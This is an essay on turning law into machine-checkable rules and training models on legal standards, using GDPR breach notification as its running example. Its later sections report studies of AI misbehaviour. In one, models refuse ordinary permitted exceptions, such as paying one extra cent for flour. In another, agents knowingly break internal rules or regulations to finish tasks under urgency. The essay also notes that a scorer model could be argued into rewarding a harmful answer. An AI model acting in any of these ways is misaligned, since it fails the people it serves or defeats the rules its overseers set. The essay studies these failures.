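| Notification sent | Wednesday 16:00 (hour 55) | Friday 11:00 (hour 98) | Friday 11:00 (hour 98) |
| Reasons for delay | Not needed | Included | Missing |
| Duty to notify within 72 hours | Fulfilled | Broken | Broken |
| Duty to send late notice with reasons | Does not arise | Fulfilled | Broken |
| Verdict | Compliant | Weakly compliant | Not compliant |

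The proof starts the same way for each log. There was a breach and the clinic is the controller, so a1 applies. The only attacking rule is a2, which the program discards because the facts do not include an unlikely risk. The clinic therefore had a duty to notify within 72 hours. On Wednesday it fulfilled that duty, and the program goes no further along the chain.

Both Friday logs lack a notification within 72 hours, so the program next checks the duty to give late notice with reasons. No rule attacks this duty, so it holds. The clinic that included reasons has fulfilled it and achieved what Governatori calls weak compliance, meaning that it compensated for every breach. The clinic that gave no reasons has broken both duties, and the chain contains no further duty that could compensate for the breaches.

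The second laptop has strong encryption, so the facts include an unlikely risk. Rule a2 applies and prevails over a1, so the clinic has no duty to notify within 72 hours. It has no duty to send a late notice either, because the program cannot prove the duty that comes before it in the chain. If the clinic notifies anyway, it still complies, because a2 permits silence but does not require it. If the encoder had written a2 as an obligation, the checker would report the notification as a violation.

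The weakly compliant verdict is open to challenge. The chain treats a clinic that forgot about the breach until Friday the same as one whose systems were down all week, if both give reasons. But reasons do not excuse an avoidable delay. Governatori himself allows that a duty may have this form without legally making up for the violation. A more faithful encoding would make feasibility a condition of the 72-hour duty and put the duty to give reasons in a separate rule. The forgetful clinic would then be non-compliant, and the clinic with failed systems could be fully compliant, as long as it notified without undue delay. The encoder therefore settles a legal question by choosing whether to use ⊗.

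### Regorous, a working checker

Regorous applies this kind of logic to a company's processes. Its inputs are a set of rules and a process model, which is a flowchart of the company's tasks in which someone has annotated each task with its effects, such as "complaint acknowledged" (Governatori, 2014, *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*).

Regorous generates every route through the flowchart and follows each one task by task. After each task, it updates the facts and adds any new obligations to those carried over from earlier tasks. It then sorts the obligations into fulfilled, broken and pending, and checks whether later tasks compensate for any that are broken. If it finds a problem, it lists the routes, tasks, rules and obligations involved. A process is fully compliant if every route through it is compliant.

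The rules also specify how long a duty lasts. Some duties, such as acknowledging a complaint made by phone, require immediate action. Others can be met at any time before a deadline. Prohibitions can apply for a whole period, such as a ban on seeking payment of a disputed bill while the complaint is unresolved. A duty can also remain in force after it is breached. For example, a telecoms company that misses the two-day limit for acknowledging an emailed complaint must still acknowledge it.

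The duty in Article 33(1) can be met at any time before a deadline and stays in force if the deadline is missed. If the clinic has not given notice, Regorous could report the duty as pending 20 hours after the clinic becomes aware of the data breach, and as broken but still in force after 80 hours. The labels "permitted" and "prohibited" that Compliance Reasoner learned cannot express either state.

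Governatori tested Regorous in May and June 2012 on Australia's new consumer code for telecoms companies, which was due to take effect that September. The test covered the part on handling complaints, about 100 paragraphs plus some 120 defined terms. Encoding this material took 176 rules, 33 of them for definitions. A company subject to the code took part, and its staff helped to draw formal process models because it had none.

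Regorous found several places where the company's existing processes would break the new code. The company already knew about some of them, but others were new to its analysts, who accepted them as genuine. The company then changed its processes and added new ones, producing six process models. The largest had 41 tasks and 12 decision points, and checking it took about 40 seconds on a laptop.

This is good evidence that the method can find real problems before a law takes effect. It is weaker evidence of the method's accuracy, because Governatori does not report how many alarms were false or how many problems Regorous missed. The code also hardly tested the more distinctive parts of the logic. The 176 rules needed only seven priorities and two compensations, whereas the two sentences of Article 33(1) need one of each.

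In *A Short Introduction to the Regorous Compliance by Design Methodology*, Governatori reports further pilot projects in banking, insurance and construction. He acknowledges that checking every route is computationally intractable in general, but says this has not been a problem in practice. Regorous can also replay the log of what a company did, which should be easier because each case in a log followed only one route. An auditor could use it to replay the clinic's three logs.

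### A shared format for legal rules

LegalRuleML is a standard format from the standards organisation OASIS for exchanging legal rules between programs, so that the same law doesn't have to be encoded separately for every tool. It marks up the logical content of a rule, including its obligations and permissions. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) describes DAPRECO, which encodes provisions of the GDPR, as the largest freely available collection of rules in the format.

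Wiles also notes that LegalRuleML does not define which obligations follow from a rule and a set of facts. That depends on the logic a tool applies, so two tools could produce different verdicts on the Friday logs from the same file. DAPRECO uses input/output logic, which treats a norm as a pair of conditions and consequences, not as a statement that can be true or false. Wiles's reimplementation covers the core of this logic but not reasoning about what follows a violation. It could therefore derive the clinic's duty to notify but not what the clinic owes after missing the limit.

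### What people still have to supply

As with the Catala-style program, somebody had to classify the facts in the three logs before the proof could start. In Regorous, the people who annotate tasks have to do this. Regorous would accept "late notice with reasons" even if the only reason given were "we were busy". Governatori also says that Regorous cannot monitor or audit work in which staff choose freely what to do and when, unless a computer system records the events.

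People also have to set the priorities, and a missing one can be hard to notice. Suppose the clinic adds a house rule that permits staff to wait for a manager's approval before notifying, and nobody ranks a1 above it. While staff are waiting, the two rules conflict, and the program derives neither the duty nor the permission. Both Friday logs then pass because there is no duty to violate. The priority between a1 and a2 is easy to set because the article contains the word "unless", but no statute mentions the clinic's house rules.

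Encoding is also slow. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, cite anecdotal reports that an experienced person can encode only four or five pages a day. At that rate, encoding the GDPR, which fills 88 pages of the EU's Official Journal, would take about a month. A large company could easily afford that for one law, but it is subject to many laws and would also have to annotate its processes.

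Disagreement between encoders may be a bigger problem than cost. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders separately encoded the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act in Defeasible Deontic Logic. About 3 percent of their rules matched in meaning at first, and between 26 and 53 percent matched after the coders agreed on common terms. Some of the remaining differences were probably stylistic and would not affect a verdict, but others may have mattered, like the choice between a chain and separate rules for late notification. The researchers also tried having language models draft the rules, but left out the superiority relation because it was so rare in their text.

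## Words the rule leaves open

When people encode the same statute differently, they often disagree about what one of its words covers. A clinic, its regulator and a programmer can all read Article 33(1) of the GDPR carefully and still reach different answers about when the clinic became "aware" of a breach. Philosophers have argued about such words since the 1940s, and they still disagree about whether the words are difficult to apply only in unusual cases.

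### Vehicles in the park

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in a 1945 paper on verifiability. Suppose a substance passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. The definition of gold does not settle whether the substance is gold, because nobody considered such a case when defining it. Waismann distinguished this from vagueness, which a stricter definition can fix. "Heap", for example, is vague because people use it loosely. Even a strictly defined word has open texture, because nobody can foresee every case it might have to cover.

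H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, brought the idea into law and extended it to ordinary vagueness. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubt around it. If a rule bans vehicles from a park, a car is in the core of "vehicle", while a bicycle or a toy car is in the penumbra, where the judge has to exercise discretion. Hart did not think legislators should try to eliminate the penumbra, because they would then be deciding cases they could not yet imagine.

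Lon Fuller of Harvard replied in 1958 that even the easy cases are settled by the rule's purpose. He imagined local patriots mounting a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. (*Closing the Loop* attributes a similar example, with a tank, to Hart, but it is Fuller's.) The truck is a vehicle by any definition, yet few people would apply the ban to it. Fuller concluded that a car seems an easy case only because everyone already knows what such a ban is for. He also imagined a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One passenger nods off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train, and another has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. The first breaks the rule as worded, although it is meant to keep out people like the second.

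These examples show that a word's plain meaning can give the wrong answer, which is different from giving no answer. An official who lets the truck in is departing from the text, perhaps rightly. Hart's idea of a core of settled meaning therefore still holds, but Fuller's objection matters to anyone who trains a model, because a model can apply a word's plain meaning correctly and still decide the case wrongly.

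The philosopher John Horty thinks courts can decide cases without a core of meaning. *Closing the Loop* sets out his account, in which precedents rank reasons. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it has a motor and reaches speeds dangerous to pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. That decision ranks danger above recreation. The next court must then call a motorised scooter a vehicle, because it is dangerous in the same way, but must not call a child's tricycle one, because it offers only recreation. An ambulance raises a reason that no court has weighed, the emergency, so the court may decide either way. Its decision extends the ranking and leaves a little less undecided for later courts.

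This explains how law can become more definite without anyone defining "vehicle", though it probably makes the process look tidier than it is. Lawyers often disagree about which reasons the earlier court relied on. "Dangerous speed" is also an open phrase, and courts have to consider new reasons as people invent new machines.

### "Aware" and "unlikely" in Article 33(1)

The European Data Protection Board narrowed both words in its Guidelines 9/2022. A controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a first hint, it must promptly start investigating, and for a short period while it does so it does not yet count as aware. The guidance therefore doesn't protect a company that keeps every incident under "preliminary review". If an employee loses an unencrypted USB stick, the controller is aware as soon as it realises the stick is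 gone, even if it never finds out whether anyone read the files.

The Board lists factors for assessing risk but gives no formula for combining them. They include the type of breach, the sensitivity and amount of the data, how easily a stranger could identify the people concerned, how badly the breach could hurt them, how many there are, and whether they are children or otherwise vulnerable. The Board says controllers who are in doubt should notify.

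The guidance helps, but "reasonably certain" and "short period" are open to interpretation too. Suppose a patient phones the clinic at 09:00 on Monday about a scam email that mentions her recent appointment. At 15:00 a technician finds a login from abroad on the booking system. At 11:00 on Tuesday the technician confirms that an intruder copied the records, and the clinic notifies the regulator on Thursday at 16:00. The phone call is only a hint, but a competent lawyer could argue that the clinic became reasonably certain either when the technician found the login or when he or she confirmed the copying. If it was the login, the 72 hours ended on Thursday at 15:00 and the notification is an hour late. If it was the confirmation, the clinic had until Friday at 11:00.

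A rule-derived case would settle the question without showing that the verdict depended on Monday afternoon, because its label is a single word. The Catala-style program returns minus 1 hours left if the clinic enters 73 hours since awareness, and 19 if it enters 53. The deontic checker uses whatever entry is in its log for whether notice came in time.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports the view of Australian commentators that a provision requiring judgement needs a human decision-maker. The program and the checker leave a place for one, but that person will usually be an employee of the clinic, who has a motive to enter 53 and may not realise that the number is a legal judgement.

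### Measuring disagreement about a rule

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) measures how much language models disagree about whether a chatbot's reply complies with a rule. The researchers took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 and rephrased them as commands, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment." They filtered WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, by language and length, then drew 5,000 replies at random. They gave five open models (two Qwen, two Gemma and one Llama) the rule, the request and the reply, and had each model answer yes or no.

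The measure of disagreement is entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of the panel that gives the answer y. Suppose a clinic sends one patient's appointment reminder to another patient by mistake, and five models judge whether it must notify. If three answer yes and two answer no,

D = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97.

A split of four to one gives 0.72, and unanimity gives 0.

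On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. The models disagreed most about a rule that a reply must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The panel was not unanimous on 94 percent of the replies, and the average entropy was 0.81, which implies that about half of the replies split the panel three to two.

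Some of this probably has little to do with open texture. The models had to answer yes or no, with no option to say that a rule was irrelevant to the request. If a user asked for a pasta recipe, the models would still have to decide whether the reply clearly recognises a right to equality. He and colleagues criticise Constitutional AI for never checking whether a rule applies, but their own test doesn't check this either.

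They tried two remedies, both with parallels in law. In the first, they told the models how to interpret the rule, using twelve instructions based on the principles that American judges use to read statutes. A "narrow" instruction confines the model to the ordinary meaning of the words, and a "broad" one favours the purpose. Others are more specific, such as giving every word some effect or treating a list as complete. They tested these on the five rules that had divided the panel most:

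| Rule (shortened) | Entropy with no instruction | With the best instruction | With the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Assume little about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The best instruction removed between a quarter and a third of the entropy. But no single instruction was best for every rule, and on two rules the worst one slightly increased disagreement. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the twelve instructions resolved more disagreement than it created among models that had previously agreed. A developer who picks the instruction that produces the most agreement also has no particular reason to think it produces the right reading.

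Restricting the permitted interpretations can raise entropy even if the models follow instructions, although He and colleagues argue that it cannot. If four interpretations lead to yes and one to no, the entropy D is 0.72. Ruling out three of the four yes interpretations leaves a one-to-one split, which has an entropy of 1.

Even without the instruction, all five models leaned on average towards broad readings, though most favoured narrow ones on a few rules. A developer who uses a model to score answers against a policy has therefore chosen an approach to interpretation, probably without knowing which.

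### Rewriting the rule

The second remedy changes the rule. A small Qwen model proposed new wordings, and a larger one, Qwen2.5-32B, judged replies under each wording twelve times, once for each instruction. In the more successful version, reinforcement learning trained the small model with this reward:

reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × similarity to the original wording

Seven people then checked whether the meaning had changed. These are the best revisions that most of them accepted, with the entropy on the 5,000 test conversations:

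| Subject of the rule | Original verb | Revised wording | Entropy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and slavery | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and religion | "respect" | "not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
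| Long-term risks | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These reductions are much larger than those from the instructions, but the figures are not directly comparable because the two experiments used different rules and panels. The revision also turns a duty to speak against torture into a prohibition on favouring it. Lawyers would call that a substantial change, although most of the seven annotators did not. The models probably agree more because nearly every reply now complies. A pasta recipe, for example, does not oppose torture, but it complies with the revised rule because it does not promote torture.

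Entropy cannot distinguish a clear rule from an empty one, because a rule that every reply satisfies also scores a perfect 0. The simpler version of the method, which used only prompting, did worse, turning the rule on long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme".

The same thing could easily happen to Article 33(1). Replacing "unlikely to result in a risk" with "affects fewer than 500 people" would nearly eliminate disagreement about the exception, but it would also let a clinic avoid reporting the theft of 499 patients' HIV results. A company may rewrite its own policy this way if it likes the result, but someone who trains a model on a statute has no authority to rewrite the statute. A legislature could use the method to find the unclear parts of a draft. He et al. acknowledge that more consistent judgements may not match what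 the rule-maker intended.

### When models agree

Suppose all five models agree that the clinic need not report the misdirected reminder. Their agreement is good evidence only if they would not all make the same mistake. Models trained on much of the same text could easily do so, and four of these five also come from just two developers.

A single model can also be consistent and wrong. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 30 questions about contracts twelve times each, under slightly different conditions. It gave the same answer all twelve times on 25 questions, and four of those answers were wrong. In He and colleagues' data, the equality rule divided the five models most, but Qwen2.5-32B gave almost the same verdicts on it whichever instruction it followed, with an entropy of at most 0.03. Testing only that model would have made the rule seem clear.

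*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) bears more directly on shared bias. It compared 26 models with human examiners as graders of Thai bar exam essays. On points the grading regulations did not cover, the examiners split into a majority and a minority. Twenty-two of the models graded like the majority, and none reproduced the minority's reading, regardless of size, price or developer.

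The majority may well have been right, but the models' agreement gave no sign that qualified people disagreed. Disagreement among models is a useful reason to look at a case again, but agreement is a much weaker reason to stop looking, because trainers who use a panel of models to find open cases will tend to miss the ones where all the models share a habit.

### Steadiness and human judgement

*Silicon Formalism* (2026) cites an experiment in which some models answered the same question inconsistently in up to half of the queries. The inconsistency occurred at temperature 0, a setting that is supposed to make a model always choose its most probable next word.

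Rewording a question can also change a model's verdict, even when the facts and the legal authority stay the same. In *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), this happened with 13.8 to 23.3 percent of the verdicts that small open models gave on European human rights cases. Larger and newer models seem to change their verdicts less often. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models kept at least nine of ten verdicts after rewording. However, it tested moral dilemmas rather than legal ones, and with only ten pairs, a single changed verdict moves the score by ten points.

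It is less clear that steadier models are closer to human readers. American courts often ask how an ordinary person would understand a word, and the federal judge Kevin Newsom has asked ChatGPT that question about words such as "landscaping". *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested the practice on a large scale. The answers varied with the model, its size and the phrasing of the question, and some models' answers tracked human judgements only under certain phrasings. A stronger model might fix that, but it would not remove the objection in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) that the question assumes there is one correct answer. There may be no correct answer to whether an ambulance is a "vehicle", for example, until a court decides.

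Models also differ in how easily an advocate can sway them, according to *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026). The smaller models that resisted persuasion seemed to have trouble weighing competing arguments, while the larger models that resisted seemed to have formed their own views. Some openness to argument is desirable in a judge, but it is a risk in a model that scores answers during reinforcement learning, because the model being trained could get a high score by arguing skilfully that a harmful breach is "unlikely to result in a risk".

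### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

Human programmers also disagree about simple rules. In 2013 Lisa Shay and three co-authors gave 52 programmers the speed readings from an hour-long commute and the speed limits along the route, and asked each to write a program to issue tickets. The results ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every reading above the limit, according to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*.

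Differences in the assignment explain part of that range. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that one group had to implement the letter of the law, while others received a detailed specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked. Even for a rule as seemingly simple as a speed limit, the programmers had to decide whether a minute of continuous speeding is one offence or many, and whether to tolerate a few miles per hour over the limit. The test car had drifted over the limit on hills with its cruise control set to exactly that speed.

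Only one of the programmers was willing to drive under the code they had written, and she wanted a backdoor exempting her, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). Code requires people to make every decision about context in advance, as *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) points out, while a police officer can decide after the car has stopped.

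*One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) finds that the text of Italy's electoral law does not determine which function turns votes into seats.

Article 33(1) also has the counting problem. If an intruder copies the clinic's records on three consecutive nights, the article doesn't specify whether that is one breach or three, each with its own 72 hours. The Board's guidance allows one bundled notification for similar breaches that happen close together. The Catala-style program has a single input for the hours since awareness, so its programmer has assumed one breach, probably without thinking about it. A careful reader can at least find that assumption in the code.

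### Teaching a standard by example

Training may still suit open words better than code does. People learn what counts as careful driving from many examples, and few could define it. Courts developed much of negligence law case by case. The European Data Protection Board also teaches its standard through examples, in separate guidelines that work through 18 cases, from ransomware to misdirected post, and indicate for each whether the controller has to notify.

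A programmer who wanted to encode "unlikely to result in a risk" would have to invent a formula, perhaps two points for health data and one for every thousand people. The formula would soon go wrong because the factors interact. For example, a wrong address matters far more for a letter from an HIV clinic than for a shop's newsletter. A model trained on enough graded cases could learn many such interactions without anyone writing them down. It could also learn degrees of risk, which a definition usually leaves out.

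This argument depends on the cases, and neither DeepSeek's invented stories nor the cases that a search agent found have the right kind of labels. Several privacy lawyers would have to judge each case separately, without seeing an intended verdict, and the training target should preserve their disagreement. Suppose six lawyers out of ten think the clinic must notify. For a model that answers "notify" with probability p, the usual training loss against all ten answers is

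L = −(0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p)),

which is lowest at p = 0.6. If the trainer keeps only the majority's verdict, the loss becomes −ln p, which is lowest at p = 1. The model then learns to be certain about a case that divides lawyers.

The lawyers should also record their reasons. Two lawyers may both answer "notify", one because the data concern health and the other because nobody knows who received them. If the next case involves health data sent to another hospital by mistake, the verdicts alone don't show which reason matters more. Pairs of cases that differ in a single factor would also help show this.

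The data also need two versions of an "undetermined" label. If a case lacks a decisive fact, the model should learn to ask for it. If the lawyers know all the facts and still disagree, the model should learn to say that the point is open and set out both readings. This labelling is expensive. Ten lawyers who spend 15 minutes on each of 1,000 cases would need 2,500 hours to cover one exception in one article.

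An agent that has learned to recognise an open case still has to act. Under Article 33(1) the choice is fairly easy, because a controller in doubt about the risk should notify. If it is unclear when the controller became "aware", the agent can count from the earliest plausible moment and notify a day sooner than it may have to. A model that scores other people's conduct cannot do the same, because it would mark the clinic's Thursday notification as a violation when a court might well find that it came in time.

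## Exceptions, written and unwritten

An agent can find the exception in Article 33(1) of the GDPR even if it cannot tell whether a risk is "unlikely", because the word "unless" is in the same paragraph as the duty. Other exceptions are in separate articles. Article 2 excludes purely personal or household activities from the whole regulation, so someone who loses a phone containing friends' addresses does not have to notify anyone. Article 85 requires EU countries to exempt journalism from several chapters, including the one that contains Article 33, where this is necessary for freedom of expression, and the details of these exemptions are in national laws.

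Some exceptions are not written in any law. A clinic that could have reported a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, but reported it one minute late, has missed the limit, yet few people would want it fined.

Trainers can keep an "unless" clause by including the full paragraph it appears in, but they have to look up exemptions written elsewhere, such as the one for journalism. Unwritten exceptions, such as overlooking an extra minute past a time limit, require someone to decide that the model should learn them, and it is not obvious who may make that decision.

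### Counting the written exceptions

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, and its second paragraph lists ten exceptions, including explicit consent and medical care. If each exception can apply or not independently of the others, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the ban holds only in the one where no exception applies. A programmer can cover all 1,024 with ten conditions joined by "or". In Catala the conditions have to be joined, because the program stops when two separate exceptions apply. An eleventh exception would double the number of combinations but add only one condition to the code. A deontic checker would need one more rule and a line that gives it priority.

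Eleven cases could illustrate the list to a model, one for each exception and one where none applies. They would also fit a different rule, under which two exceptions cancel each other out. And somebody has to choose the eleven, because cases drawn at random may never include a rare exception. Suppose an exception arises in one case in 1,000. Compliance Reasoner's training set for the AI Act had 842 cases, and the chance that a random set of that size misses the exception is

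0.999⁸⁴² ≈ 0.43.

Getting the chance of missing the exception below 5 percent would take about 3,000 random cases. With ten such exceptions, a random sample of 842 cases would include all ten only about 0.4 percent of the time. Testing may not reveal the gap, since a random test set of the same size is just as likely to miss the exception. Even if the test set contains one such case, a model that ignores the exception loses only about a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

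Hu and colleagues had two cases written for every path through the statute instead of sampling cases at random from practice, so a rare exception with its own path got as many cases as a common one. They then split the cases randomly in half, which put both cases for about a quarter of the paths into the test set. As a result, two or three of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2) would probably have no training case. The path to each exception includes the words "Paragraph 1 shall not apply" but leaves out paragraph 1, which contains the ban.

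Targeted sampling, which generates cases for each exception, reduces the problem. Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026) do this in *OpenExempt* for American bankruptcy law, where exemptions let people keep some property from their creditors, such as up to $4,450 of a car's value. They encoded the federal exemptions and those of five states, including dollar caps and pairs of exemptions that nobody may claim together. Their program picks assets from a list of more than 500, describes the case using templates checked by a legal professional, and computes the right answer. They built it to test models, but it could also produce training targets, and the trainer could include a rare exemption in as many cases as they want.

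This works only for exceptions that someone has already encoded. Servantez and colleagues left out exemptions that depend on whether an item is "reasonably necessary", and they either removed references to other laws or pasted in the relevant text. A developer who has such an encoding could also run it directly and would need a model mainly to read the facts.

Targeted sampling can also make a model find exceptions too readily. Suppose the journalism exemption covers one breach in 1,000, but a trainer fills half the training set with such breaches. Suppose also that the word "newsletter" appears in 90 percent of them and in 5 percent of the other cases. About 95 percent of the training cases that mention a newsletter would then fall under the exemption, compared with less than 2 percent in practice. To correct for this, the trainer can give the extra cases less weight, or add many cases that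 resemble the exception but fall just outside it, such as a breach by a clinic that publishes a newsletter.

### Applying an exception that is in the text

Models have trouble with exceptions even when they are given the text. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten leading models a written policy and conversations between users and a chatbot, and asked which rules the chatbot had broken. When the rules were independent of one another, GPT-5.5 identified exactly the right set in 54.0 percent of cases. When the policies also contained exceptions and conditional rules, the figure was 35.3 percent.

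The policies had also grown from an average of 16 rules to 29, so exceptions explain only part of the difficulty. When GPT-5.5 judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out, its score on the harder policies rose to 51.5 percent. Finding and combining the relevant rules therefore seems to cause much of the difficulty. In one common mistake, similar to the newsletter example, models granted an exception because of a single phrase and overlooked context that ruled it out.

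Prompting a model to stop denying valid exemptions can make it grant invalid ones. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right on an invented spacecraft statute, and in all seven errors it denied an exemption to someone who qualified. A prompt that told the model to check each exemption separately cut these errors to four but led it to grant 20 exemptions wrongly, so accuracy fell from 90 to 65 percent. The researchers work for Aethis, which sells a rule engine as the alternative. They report that most of the original errors had disappeared a month later, under the same model name.

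Models may also relax a rule because the stakes are high, even when its exception does not apply. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) gave twelve models dilemmas based on professional codes, some of which have documented exceptions. On average, 95.9 percent of the recommended actions fitted the codes. A second experiment raised the stakes in cases about medical confidentiality but kept them below the threshold at which a doctor may disclose. Ten of the twelve models then did worse, and Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 92.5 to 30.0 percent. Other language models graded the answers, and no doctor or lawyer checked the cases, so the exact figures are uncertain.

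A model that scores answers during training can be lenient too. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared models' verdicts on each rule alone with their verdicts on the same rule within a full set. With the full set, verdicts shifted significantly for 64.9 to 78.9 percent of the rules, depending on the model, and nearly always towards finding fewer violations. Many of the large shifts involved rules about style, such as being concise. If the same happens with legal duties, a scorer that reads the whole policy at once will reward some answers that break it.

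### Flour for one cent too much

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, studied unwritten exceptions. They gave 303 people in the United States ten scenarios, each with a simple policy and a reason to depart from it. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has asked you not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs more. Each scenario had six levels, and each person saw one at random. In the flour scenario, the levels were prices from $10.01 to $25.

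When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3 percent of people bought it, but most of the models refused. GPT-4o's stated reason was that the friend might be upset about the extra cent. People were also willing to run a red light to help someone who had fainted (83.3 percent) and to give food stamps immediately to a family one dollar over the income limit (79.1 percent). People became stricter as the departure from the rule grew, whereas the models refused at nearly every level. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of scenario and level, and significantly less often than Google's more flexible Gemini models in 48 of them.

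Asking the models to reason within an ethical framework barely helped, because they found justifications for refusing in each one. Fine-tuning worked better. DiSorbo and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each scenario, with the participants' answers as training targets. Some copies learned only "yes" or "no", while others also learned the person's explanation. They measured the average gap between the model's refusal rate and the human rate. For the flour at $10.01, a model that always refuses has a gap of 92.3 points.

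| Average gap from human refusal rates (points) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on yes/no labels | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained on explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Explanations helped GPT-4o much more than labels did, but labels helped Gemini slightly more than explanations. DiSorbo and colleagues suggest that a large number of labels can make up for missing explanations. That doesn't account for the GPT-4o result, because GPT-4o had 303 labels per scenario, as many as Gemini, and only 50 explanations.

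Their observation that Gemini was more flexible to begin with is more helpful. A model that already says yes in some cases mainly has to learn how often to do so, and it can get that directly from labels. GPT-4o nearly always said no, and a bare "yes" doesn't show whether the reason was the single cent, the birthday or plain generosity, whereas "It's only a penny more" does. Explanations may even have hindered Gemini's training. The answers with explanations averaged 18 words, and fine-tuning trains the model to predict every word, so the verdict became a small part of the target.

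This is partly guesswork. The figures for GPT-4o are also not fully comparable, because OpenAI's system rejected many of the training files as possible usage policy violations, which left four scenarios for the labels and five for the explanations.

The transfer results in the last row are the most interesting, because the two rows above it come from tests on the scenarios the models had trained on. A copy trained on one scenario also moved closer to human judgement on the other nine. Its refusals followed the severity of each departure, so it had not simply learned to say yes more often. Oddly, Gemini did better on unfamiliar scenarios than on familiar ones, perhaps because averaging over several copies cancelled some of their errors.

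Matching human refusal rates is a strange goal for a model applying a rule, though. When a customer lived 0.01 miles outside a pizza chain's delivery area, 59.6 percent of people approved the order. A model that matched this rate would approve about six in ten such orders and refuse the rest, even though the customers all lived equally close. A benefits office that decided cases this way would treat identical families differently. The split is still useful as a sign that people disagree about the exception.

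### Newer models as judges and as agents

The models in this experiment are now old. Later tests addressed different questions, and whether the models were strict seems to depend on their role.

Newer models are very strict when they act as judges. *Silicon Formalism* gave GPT-5 a case that 61 American federal judges had also decided. A woman had suffered $750,000 worth of pain and other non-financial harm in a car accident, and the court had to choose between Kansas law, which caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which has no cap. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. The judges were right 52 percent of the time. The law required the cap in 46 percent of their cases, but they applied it in 31 percent, perhaps because they thought it was unjust to the victim. Some of them were working under a flexible standard, so a few of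 their apparent errors may have been legitimate discretion. GPT-4o, which refused to spend an extra cent on flour, also tended to avoid the cap.

As agents, models can be far too lenient. In the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, having the user mention an urgent deadline was the most effective way to make models ignore the environmental regulation. When the prompt described the regulation neutrally and mentioned a small fine, urgency reduced compliance to 9 percent or less in all twelve models, though some had complied almost as rarely without it. Telling the models to obey the law whatever the user wanted fully restored compliance in only one of them.

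Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave agents tasks they could complete only by breaking a rule. When the researchers made the agents more persistent, violations of rules in internal documents rose from 32.2 to 43.6 percent. In 98.3 percent of these violations, the agent had already seen the rule.

The difference may arise because a model judging someone else's case has no task of its own to finish. Participants in the flour experiment mostly bent rules to spare somebody a disproportionate harm, whereas the agents bent them to finish their tasks. Making agents more flexible in general could easily lead them to do this more often.

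### Who may grant an exception

A more basic objection to training on the participants' answers is that 303 people recruited online have no authority over food stamps. Their sympathy for the family is understandable, but an official may have no power to ignore the limit. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that professionals may be stricter than laypeople, and that rigid rules may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences.

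The objection is much weaker in the flour scenario, because the friend set the limit for her own benefit and would almost certainly approve the extra cent. The torn shirt scenario may not involve an exception. The shop accepts returns only in "original condition", and the shirt was torn when it arrived, so the 72.7 percent of people who accepted the return may just have read the policy sensibly.

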